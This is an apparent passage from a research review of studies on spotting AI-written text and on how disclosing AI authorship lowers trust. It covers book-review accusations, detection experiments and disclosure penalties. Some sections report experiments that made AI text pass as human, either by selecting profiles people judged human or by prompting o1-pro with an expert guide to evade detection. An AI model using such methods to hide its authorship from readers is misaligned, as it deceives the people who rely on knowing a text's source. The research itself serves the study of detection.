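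Readers of the German essays often objected to repetition. Of the participants' reasons that Doru and colleagues analysed, 176 in all, 22 concerned repetition and 14 redundancy, together about a fifth. Another 24 concerned coherence, usually the lack of a common thread, and only three concerned errors of fact. Of the 22 remarks about repetition, 20 were about the essay that the reader believed ChatGPT had written. One humanities scholar complained that the last paragraph roughly repeated the text before it, as if the author had "forgotten" writing it. A conclusion that adds nothing can therefore arouse suspicion, even in an essay, where readers expect a conclusion.

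These complaints accompanied suspicion of AI but didn't reliably predict whether the reader was right. Repetition may have been more common in the AI essays because the researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 write each one in sections and then joined them. The study also provides little evidence about lists, because the researchers gave both essays in a pair the same outline and made their formatting as similar as they could.

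### Hunches and explanations

Velasquez and Teston doubt that readers always know what made them suspicious. They use the term *felt sense* for a hunch that readers have before they can explain it. Their participants read abstracts by undergraduates and versions that a model had written or helped to write, then explained their guesses in focus groups or an online survey. One wrote, "It's hard to say exactly what tipped me off."

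When participants did name cues, they often disagreed about what the cues meant. Some thought that following the conventions of an abstract pointed to AI, and others thought it pointed to a student. They agreed more about an opening rhetorical question, which came up in five of the six focus groups and was seen as human. Some attributed lists of three, strictly parallel sentences and the word "delve" to AI because of rumours, articles or what they had heard on university committees.

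Explaining a hunch sometimes weakened it. The longer one participant explained an answer, the more likely the opposite answer seemed. Others grew uncomfortable when they heard themselves assume that a clumsy sentence must be a student's. The cues readers cite may therefore be justifications they found after making up their minds. This also applies to Wikipedia editors, who have to justify a tag to their colleagues. Counting the reasons people give shows which signs they consider respectable evidence.

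### Suspicion in book reviews

For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted a score of 5 or more as suspicion. To check the model, Dibia scored 50 of the reviews without seeing its scores and reached the same verdict on 49.

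By this measure, 38 reviews, or 4.4%, contained an accusation. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and lower in the other six categories. The generative AI category had only 37 reviews, and all 13 accusations in it were about three books. Without that category, the overall rate would be 3.0%. Dibia used the reviews that Amazon ranks as most helpful and deliberately included many one-star reviews, so even the 3.0% rate reflects prominent criticism rather than the opinions of buyers in general.

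The reviewers who suspected AI were also more likely to complain about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation, including bad grammar, repetition and weak organisation (d = 0.78). Here d is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. These reviewers complained less often about matters such as misleading titles or damaged copies (d = −0.66).

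Dibia suggests that disappointed readers explain their disappointment by suspecting AI, and that this suspicion then lowers their trust just as an AI label would. The first claim is plausible, but the reviews can't establish the second, because a reader who finds a book thin may give it one star whether or not they blame a chatbot. Some readers may also have noticed the style first and then judged the content more harshly.

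Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify by their main evidence, eight relied on prose style, seven on shallow content and four on poor writing. Seven gave no evidence. One reviewer of a book about AI cited its em dashes, its "three point sentences" and the way it kept returning to the same topic.

Dibia proposes two mechanisms. Under the first, *topical concentration*, a book about AI makes readers think of AI authorship, and such books may also contain more AI text. To hold disappointment constant, Dibia compared only reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content. Of the 123 who had read a book in an AI-related category, 13.0% also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of the 136 who had read a non-technical book.

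That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 13.0% represents 16 reviews, and at least nine of them must be of the three heavily accused books, because the other books in the AI-related categories drew only seven accusations in total. All three were self-published, and self-published books in general attracted more suspicion. If a model did write parts of these three books, their readers may simply have recognised its work.

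The second mechanism is *artifact detection*, in which readers notice traces of how a book was made. Reviewers of gardening books complained of odd images in a colouring book, photographs of the wrong plants and an author who seemed not to exist. Readers can notice these problems without judging the prose, so the 5.7% for gardening is poor evidence that stylistic signs make readers suspicious, although some of those reviewers did object to the writing.

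Neither mechanism explains the six accusations against computer security books. All six were against study guides for one organisation's certification exams, and none mentioned an artifact. Such guides are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives. This is a problem for the mismatch view, because the genre requires formulaic writing.

### "AI-generated" as an insult

Two reviewers attributed books published in 2018 and 2019 to AI, though both came out years before ChatGPT. One wrote in 2025 that a machine-learning textbook read "like copied from ChatGPT". Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing. A reviewer of a security guide gave AI as one of several possible explanations for its prose: "AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

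Those two accusations are certainly false positives, but in most other cases nobody knows who wrote the text. Dibia considered checking the books with AI detectors but decided against it. In earlier research, leading detectors had flagged 97% of literary passages from models given ordinary prompts but only 3% from a model trained further on a particular author's books, so a book that passed could still be AI-written. Morgenstern and colleagues did not try to check the tags. Some tags rest on strong evidence, such as a user's admission or leftover code from a chatbot, but a promotional tone or a familiar word proves little.

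Books that drew at least one accusation of AI use ranked no worse on the bestseller lists than the rest. The most accused book still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews blamed AI. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so a book whose sales had collapsed because of such accusations wouldn't be in the sample.

In conversation, accusing someone of using AI may have little to do with style. Morgenstern and colleagues asked students why someone would answer a defence of ghosting with "this feels very chatgpt". Many pointed to the dashes or the even-handed tone, but others thought the accuser simply disliked the defence and wanted to end the discussion. One student called the remark an attack on "the speaker not their argument", and another wrote that it "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

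## How accurately untrained and practised readers identify AI text

Those accusations can't show how often suspicious readers are right, because nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote most of the books and articles involved. Researchers measure accuracy by asking people to judge texts of known origin. In these tests, accuracy has ranged from slightly below chance to almost perfect.

### Why untrained readers score near chance

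*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 people, using models older than ChatGPT. GPT-2 or GPT-3, trained further on self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers looking for work, wrote new profiles of 30 to 90 words. In the three main experiments, each participant judged 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-written. Average accuracy was 50 to 52%, about what guessing would achieve. It did not improve when participants were offered a bonus for good scores or told after each answer whether they were right.

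The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, which suggests that they relied on some of the same misleading cues. Jakesch and colleagues looked for these cues by comparing the features that made participants suspicious with the features that actually distinguished the AI profiles.

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
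|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Unusual word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Words about family | −9% | No clear difference |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear difference |

Participants rightly suspected repetition and nonsense, but gave both too little weight. They also suspected grammatical problems, unusual word pairs and long words, which were in fact signs of a human author. They trusted profiles that mentioned family or used "I", although the models wrote that way about as often as people did.

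A separate group of 1,300 people marked profiles as repetitive or nonsensical without guessing who wrote them. Attributing a profile to AI whenever at least one in three of these people had marked it for either fault gave the right answer 58.8% of the time. The profiles therefore contained some usable evidence, but participants in the main experiments also relied on bad cues, which cancelled its benefit.

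Jakesch and colleagues then showed that a model could be used to exploit those cues. They trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human, generated a large new batch of profiles, and drew a sample from the top-scoring fifth. New participants judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. One of the selected profiles mentions a husband, two brothers and 20 years in Denver. GPT-2 could already write details like these, so passing for human didn't require a more capable model.

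Other groups of readers have done little better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a poetry experiment in which readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers a study in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. It also covers a study in which spine surgeons couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from those by human applicants.

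*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes from 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people that readers can't reliably recognise AI-written news. This is weaker evidence than would be expected from a sample that size, because about 98% of the news items were AI-written. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 of them concerned human writing. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, released in 2024.

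### Five readers who were nearly always right together

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers through the freelancing site Upwork to judge whether nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. The human articles came from publications such as the New York Times and Smithsonian Magazine, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. For every article, the readers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

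Four of the readers seldom used language models, or never used them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human ones for AI, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used models for writing or editing, caught 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. These five "experts" judged 300 articles in five batches of 60, and the researchers never told them which answers were wrong. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300.

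| Batch | AI articles caught by the majority | Caught by individual experts | False positives by individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% | 0–7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23% |

For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guide. They then told o1-pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that a reader using the guide would not recognise as AI-written. The experts' majority vote was still correct on all 60 articles, and it never labelled a human-written article as AI-written in any batch, but the experts were less confident.

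Individual experts were much less reliable than their majority vote. They made an average of 28 mistakes each on the 300 articles, with individual totals from 12 to 64. The least accurate expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, much as the readers of the Airbnb profiles had. Because o1-pro used both, this expert missed every humanised article. The other experts relied on different clues and usually outvoted such mistakes, but someone who reads a suspicious post alone has nobody to correct them.

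The researchers selected the experts by performance as well as by frequent use of ChatGPT, although the paper's title mentions only the latter. After a pilot with one outstanding reader, they tested ten more people with experience editing AI text, using five articles that most of the pilot group had got wrong. Five people passed. To join the experts, they then had to score at least 90% on the first full batch, and four did, so six of the ten didn't qualify. This selection partly explains the experts' high scores on the first batch, but the other four batches were a fair test.

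The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as "not only ... but also" or lists of exactly three items, in 36%. Originality and quotations each appeared in more than a fifth. One expert noticed the names GPT-4o used, and 63% of its articles included an Emily or a Sarah. The experts also recognised formulaic, vaguely optimistic conclusions. One took an ending that contained both "testament" and "beacon of hope" as a sign of AI.

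The less practised readers tended to treat any fancy word as suspicious. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, as the Vermont students did, and this caused many of their false positives. The experts knew which words the models overused, but even this knowledge could mislead them, because some human journalists write "delve" and "crucial". At least some of the experts took dashes as a sign of a human author, months before the opposite belief became popular online.

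### How both results can hold

The two studies set readers quite different tasks. Participants spent a median of 14 seconds on each profile, while Russell and colleagues' readers read 8 to 12 articles an hour, with average lengths of 625 to 816 words depending on the batch. If every 100 words supplied independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (an invented figure), a reader who started at even odds would be 60% sure after 100 words and 94% sure after 700. Real cues overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but longer texts can also contain cues that a short profile has no room for, such as an empty conclusion or a series of experts who all talk alike.

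Length can't be the whole explanation, because the less practised readers also saw full articles and still did badly. Frequent AI use doesn't seem to be enough either. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used AI more often were no better at recognising its writing. One of Russell and colleagues' less practised readers used chatbots every day, but not for writing. People who edit AI drafts probably learn to recognise AI writing because they know AI wrote the drafts and have to pay attention to the wording. In effect, they study hundreds of labelled examples, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

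The type of model may also matter as much as practice. Jakesch and colleagues trained theirs to imitate profiles, whereas Russell and colleagues used commercial assistants, whose default style comes partly from preference training. Someone who knows the words ChatGPT often uses may recognise nothing in text from a model trained on Airbnb profiles. AI detectors had the same difficulty with a model trained on one author's books. Neither team varied length, practice and type of model separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

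### Learning from feedback

Milička and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers get better at spotting AI text if they are told when they are wrong. They took Czech texts from many genres, had GPT-4o continue each from its first 500 words, and cut the human and AI continuations to about 100 words. Each of the 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, saw 17 pairs and chose the text they thought a person had written. One randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair, and the other saw its results only at the end.

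Readers who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial. However, these readers chose between two texts, which is easier than judging one. In the standard model from signal detection theory, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, so the trained readers were still far less accurate than Russell and colleagues' experts.

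Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when the human text seemed more readable as when the AI text did. With feedback, they were still more than three times as high. A few people in the group without feedback were repeatedly wrong, probably because they stuck to a bad rule, but nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern.

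Feedback didn't change people's average confidence (4.2 out of 7 with it, 4.3 without), but it did change how their confidence related to their accuracy. Without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and people who chose the highest rating did worse than chance. With feedback, the most confident answers were right much more often, though the overall link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant. A teacher who feels certain that a student used ChatGPT, but has never had such guesses checked, has little reason to trust that certainty.

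It is unclear why feedback worked here but failed with the freelancers' profiles, the only profiles on which Jakesch and colleagues tried it. GPT-4o's more consistent style probably gave the Czech participants something to learn. They also saw a human text beside each correction for comparison. The experiment took place in one session with one model, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts or whether it carries over to other models.

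### When writers expect a detector

People who use AI often try to hide it. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with access to a Claude chatbot, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their pieces. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They didn't know that both writers had access to the chatbot. The judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

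Tabach found no clear difference between the two groups' pieces in vocabulary, sentence length, contractions, pronouns or the amount of text copied from the chatbot, and concluded that the judges noticed something these measures don't capture. That is possible, but a sample of 41 pieces could easily be too small to reveal differences in the measured features.

Much of the result also comes from one warned writer who never used the chatbot. Judges chose this writer's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those pieces, the figure for warned writers falls to 52.1%, which is not significantly different from chance on Tabach's test (p is about 0.07). The test also treats all the judgments as independent, although the same judges and pieces recur many times. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning makes AI-assisted text seem more human. The judges' success with the one writer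 who worked without the chatbot is perhaps more interesting, since they based most of their decisions on a preview of only 150 words.

### The models of 2026

There appears to be no published test of practised readers on 2026 models. The newest model that Russell and colleagues used, o1-pro, dates from December 2024. The two doctoral students in the "rather than" experiment couldn't tell passages by GPT models from human ones, but they saw only short extracts from research papers. An editor who could spot GPT-4o may not be able to spot GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

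Practised readers may lose some of their skill, because several of the best-known tells have faded and most tells belong to a single family of models. One of Russell and colleagues' experts, who knew ChatGPT but had never used Claude, caught only 80% of Claude's articles and mistook 30% of the human articles in that batch for AI text. Three other experts who didn't know Claude did well, so some readers can overcome the handicap of not knowing a model.

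Recent AI writing still differs from human writing in ways that software can recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether a range of models could tell who had written each of tens of thousands of documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. The commercial detector Pangram, whose maker employs one of the researchers, did about equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The models' explanations cited features that earlier researchers had also found in AI writing. These results do not show whether people can still notice enough of those features to identify AI text.

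### Who bears the false positives

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how much of the writing comes from AI. If lecturers with the accuracy reported in the review read 100 theses, 20 of them written by AI, they would correctly flag about 11 as AI and wrongly flag about 29, so nearly three-quarters of their accusations would be false. If they were as accurate as the average individual expert in Russell and colleagues' study, about one accusation in five would still be false.

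An accusation of AI use can do harm even if it fails. Desai and colleagues report that in May 2026 people accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The writer was cleared of misconduct.

Judgments based on style may especially affect people who write in English as a second language. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) examined nearly 80,000 peer reviews from ICLR, a large AI conference where reviewers don't see authors' names. Papers by authors in countries where English is less widely spoken received lower scores and more complaints about clarity. The gap narrowed only slightly after ChatGPT became available, and for most groups the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was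 authors in China, whose papers were no longer rated more harshly than others.

Interviews with 14 conference participants suggest one reason why better grammar didn't help more. Before ChatGPT, reviewers took missing plurals and wrong tenses as signs of a non-native writer, and some trusted the research less because of them. Afterwards, they took "delve", "meticulous" and flowery phrasing as signs that the author had used ChatGPT, and inferred from this that the author wasn't a native speaker. One reviewer asked, "if you can't make your writing right, then how can I trust you?" She then realised that she had just said the same about grammatical errors, and acknowledged that authors could be faulted either way.

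Lepp and Smith didn't measure how often reviewers wrongly suspected ChatGPT use, and a sample of 14 volunteers can't show how common such reasoning is. Many of these suspicions may well be correct, since several interviewees did use ChatGPT to polish their papers. Even a correct suspicion can harm an author unfairly, because polished wording doesn't show whether an experiment was sound. Native speakers who use ChatGPT may attract less suspicion if they can spot and remove its odd phrases. Some interviewees said they did this too, correcting their English with ChatGPT and then removing anything that might reveal its use.

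## What an AI label does to trust in a text and its author

A reviewer who trusts a paper less after reading "delve" may suspect ChatGPT, dislike the word or have noticed a weakness in the research. Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that AI wrote a text by showing two groups the same text and telling only one that AI was involved. Any systematic difference in the ratings must then come from the label. If the labelled text scores lower, the difference is called the *disclosure penalty*.

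### Airbnb hosts

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on how an AI label affects trust. Some of the same researchers later showed that people are bad at recognising AI-written profiles. In the 2019 experiments, participants read real Airbnb profiles of 37 to 58 words, all written by people, and rated from 0 to 100 whether each host kept a clean and safe home, would care about a guest's needs and would not cheat or harm anyone. Because all three ratings are about the host, their average measures trust in the author rather than belief in the profile's claims.

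In the first experiment, 389 people rated the same ten profiles. The researchers told one group that the hosts had written the profiles. They told the other group that an AI system had written them, and showed that group a ten-second video of the supposed system. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64.

The researchers then told just under 200 new participants that AI had written some of the ten profiles, without saying which. They also asked them to rate each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". For hosts whom people in an earlier study had found trustworthy, trust was 2.5 points lower for each step towards AI. For hosts whom those people had distrusted, it was only about 0.8 points lower. Some participants may have distrusted a host first and then decided that AI wrote the profile.

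To rule that out, the third experiment used 30 new profiles that a separate group had already rated as AI-like or human-like. Each of the 208 participants saw five of each kind. A control group believed that people had written all the profiles, and trusted the hosts with AI-like profiles slightly more (71.1 against 69.3). The other three groups believed that AI had written some of them. Compared with the control group, their trust in hosts with AI-like profiles fell relative to their trust in hosts with human-like ones. This relative drop was 3.1 points when no profile had a label, 4.4 when labels gave each profile's supposed origin, and 5.0 when participants had to judge each profile's origin before rating the host. Part of the drop came from higher ratings for the human-like profiles. Without labels, the AI-like ones scored only about 0.9 points lower than in the control group. The 3.1-point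 drop was statistically significant only in an analysis that allowed for some participants being more trusting than others.

Readers distrusted text they thought was written by AI only when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human texts. Jakesch and colleagues named this the *replicant effect*, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. One explanation is that when every host uses the same tool, using it doesn't distinguish one host from another.

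In their comments on profiles they thought AI had written, participants complained of missing emotion and authenticity but rarely questioned accuracy. Some resented the host for being "a bit lazy". More than three years before ChatGPT came out, some participants already saw personal details and a casual style as signs of a human writer, and one associated AI with "lists of irrelevant information".

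### Professors, letter writers and storytellers

Later experiments found the same penalty in many kinds of work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona news article, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it. It also fell among people who often used AI.

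Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that their research had more than 3,000 participants and that disclosure lowered trust whether or not people already suspected AI. A separate paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into how typical the behaviour seems, how committed the person seems and how authentic the work seems. These are judgments about conduct, and many of the tasks involved no text to believe or disbelieve.

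In the Tokyo study *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, the more of a text readers were told AI had generated or edited, the more their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, goodwill, competence and likability fell. The study collected 990 pairs of ratings from 261 people in Japan, who rated an author before and after being told about AI use. The 18 texts ranged from an apology letter to an encyclopedia entry. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all of them, but the researchers told participants that AI had generated or edited anywhere from 0% to 100% of the text, and highlighted a random selection of sentences to match. Ratings of trustworthiness, goodwill and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after being told that AI had contributed 10% of it.

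Of the 929 comments in which participants explained their ratings, 132 concerned what the researchers call stylistic awkwardness. Readers described the writing as "mechanical", "cold" or "unnatural". These comments don't show that the style itself lowered trust, because participants wrote them after the disclosure, and the highlighted sentences came from the same model as the rest. One reader who had learned that AI produced 40% of a text complained of too many unnatural expressions, but any such expressions had been there when the reader gave the first rating. The label probably made readers notice faults they had passed over, or see faults in ordinary sentences.

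*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found a similar effect. When readers learned that ChatGPT had generated content for an essay or story, they were less willing to shortlist it and rated it lower for originality, creativity and emotional authenticity. They also gave lower ratings for grammar and organisation, which a label can't change. A reader who hears that AI wrote a text may therefore find signs of AI writing in it afterwards, and remember them as the reason for the distrust.

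The largest body of evidence concerns enjoyment. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants read creative writing by ChatGPT and were given different information about its author. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried to reduce this penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably. Their statistical analysis suggests that readers rated the writing lower because it seemed less authentic.

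*Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early study of the same kind, suggested an exception. Disclosing AI authorship lowered ratings of poems for quality, creativity and enjoyment, but mostly when the poem was in the first person. This makes intuitive sense, since a model has no experience of its own to describe as "I". However, the difference was small, and changing the perspective did not reduce the penalty in later work, which suggests that the difference was not dependable. Lower ratings also don't necessarily mean that readers believed the poems less.

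### Whether readers believe the text less

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports the most informative experiments on how an AI label affects belief. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. Half of the 16 were the original human versions, and the rest were versions by ChatGPT. Some participants rated the accuracy of each claim on a six-point scale, and others rated how likely they would be to share it.

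Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's versions of headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones, by 0.23 points. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, about enough to cancel that advantage. Human headlines mistakenly labelled as AI-generated lost about as much. By comparison, readers rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. Averaged over accuracy and sharing, the AI label lowered scores by 2.7% of the scale and a "False" label lowered them by 9.3%, so readers didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning untrue.

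In the second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi varied how they explained the label. They told some participants that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style, others that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had no significant effect with the first two explanations. It lowered ratings with the third, and by about the same amount with no explanation, so readers seem to assume that AI worked alone unless told otherwise.

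Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that gentler wording doesn't help, perhaps because the two pairs of researchers asked about different things. Whether a headline is true doesn't depend on who polished it, but a client may well feel that a designer who used AI at all has done less of the work.

The same distinction appears in earlier research that Altay and Gilardi describe. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy but not less accurate, and that the loss of trust was much smaller when readers saw a list of the AI's sources. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that an AI label on human-written headlines lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 when they saw both AI and human labels. Contrast seems to increase the penalty, as in the Airbnb experiments, but participants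 who saw only one kind of label still rated AI-labeled headlines as less accurate.

Only ten of the 47 journalism studies in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* tested disclosure. Their results, like those of the review as a whole, were mostly null or conditional. Readers were more sceptical when a disclosure implied full automation and didn't mention human oversight. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, one-line disclosures and detailed disclosures on political and lifestyle news, and also concludes that only some disclosures reduce trust. About two-thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures.

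The review counts the directions of effects without combining their sizes, so many of its null results may be small penalties that the studies couldn't detect. The median study had about 336 participants. With two equal groups and one rating per person, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It could easily miss a penalty as small as the one on headlines.

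### Research blogs, policy messages and office email

In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) had 366 people in eleven countries read a blog post about food research. Either a researcher or GPT-4 had written the post, and the stated author was sometimes false. Saying that AI had written it had no significant effect on its rated quality or on readers' intention to share it, reread it or look up the research.

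The researchers conclude that people do not distrust AI text when its authorship is disclosed, but they didn't ask whether readers believed the findings. Over 80% of the participants had at least a master's degree, so they may not resemble ordinary readers. The disclosure was also unusually reassuring, since it stated that the researchers had reviewed and edited the content and took "full responsibility" for it. By Altay and Gilardi's account, a label like this should do little harm.

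Studies of political messages test persuasion more directly. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels. Supporting a policy isn't the same as believing a fact, but readers who dismissed the messages' claims would presumably not have changed their views so much.

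*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) did find that an AI label affected readers' probability estimates. In the study, 232 professionals read an email exchange in which one employee advises another, and estimated before and after reading it how likely the second employee was to follow the advice. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" under the adviser's name. The label reduced the shift in estimates by about 7 points out of 100, compared with 19 points for a weak argument instead of a strong one and 21 for an unreliable adviser instead of a reliable one.

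The participants with the label responded to argument quality and reliability as much as the others did, so they were still weighing the content. But they were predicting what a colleague would do, and someone might think the advice sound and still expect the label to deter the colleague.

### One experiment on both outcomes

Most of these researchers measured either trust in the author or a response to the content, so the penalties they found are hard to compare. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) measured both in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. Each of 547 people read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT praised remote work. They then learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine it, or that AI had written it without JT's help or oversight. On seven-point scales, they rated JT's trustworthiness and how likely they were to use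 the information in forming their own opinion.

When AI had written everything, trust in JT was 1.4 points lower for both the post and the email. Willingness to use the information was 0.9 points lower for the post and 1.3 lower for the email, so readers of the email marked down the content nearly as much as the author. The reported effect size is more than twice as large for trust (0.19) as for willingness to use the information (0.08), but part of that difference arises because answers to the single question about use varied more from person to person.

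Help from AI reduced trust much less than full AI writing did. It lowered trust in JT by 0.8 points for the post but made no significant difference for the email, and it didn't significantly reduce willingness to use the information in either. The penalty for full AI writing appeared even though each participant saw only one text, whereas the replicant effect would suggest that it requires a visible mixture of AI and human writing. By 2025, though, people generally knew that some of their colleagues used ChatGPT and others didn't. JT had also let AI write an opinion, while the Airbnb hosts had supposedly used a tool that the site gave everyone.

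| What readers rated | Source | Effect of saying that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the author | Jakesch and colleagues | In a mixed set, 4.4 points lower out of 100 relative to human-like profiles; no difference when AI had supposedly written every profile |
| Trust in the author | Schilke and Reimann, reported by Ober | 16 to 20% lower in three examples |
| Trust in the author | Sahebi and colleagues | 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale if AI wrote everything |
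| Enjoyment and appreciation | Raj and colleagues | 6.2% lower on average |
| Accuracy of a claim | Altay and Gilardi | 0.1 to 0.2 points lower on a six-point scale; no significant effect if AI only polished or drafted |
| Views on a policy | Gallegos and colleagues | No difference |
| Chance that a colleague follows advice | Karabelnicoff and Madsen | Rises by 7 points less out of 100 |
| Willingness to use the content | Sahebi and colleagues | 0.9 to 1.3 points lower on a seven-point scale if AI wrote everything |
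| Intention to share or follow up | Keenan and colleagues | No significant difference |

The pattern in the table partly reflects how much work readers thought AI had done. The largest penalties in Sahebi and colleagues' experiment came from a statement that the sender had contributed nothing to the email, which few senders would volunteer. Some researchers compared an AI label with an explicit statement of human authorship rather than with no label. That can widen the gap, because such a statement may improve readers' opinion of the author. In the Tokyo study, some participants raised their ratings after learning that a text contained no AI writing.

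### Whether a tell can cost more than a label

A tell would seem to reduce trust by no more than a label does, because a tell only makes AI authorship more likely, while a label makes readers nearly certain of it. In the earlier invented example, a tell raised the probability of AI authorship from 0.30 to 0.56, a little over a third of the way to certainty. If trust fell in proportion, the tell would reduce it by a little over a third as much as a label would. Many readers would also miss the tell. The Airbnb experiment fits this reasoning, since the AI-like profiles fell behind the human-like ones by less without labels (3.1 points) than with them (4.4), though the difference is too small to rule out chance.

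Trust may not fall in proportion to suspicion. Among the Airbnb participants who had to judge whether AI wrote each profile, those who leaned only slightly towards AI (4 on a six-point scale) trusted the host about as little as those who were certain. Overall, participants who made these judgements lowered their trust in AI-like profiles at least as much as those who saw labels, so readers who actively look for AI may not need a label to become distrustful.

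Concealing AI use could reduce trust further. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. A reader who notices signs of AI writing in an unlabelled post may feel they have caught the author hiding something. An author who discloses AI use can also explain that they checked the facts, while a reader judging only by the style may assume that AI did everything.

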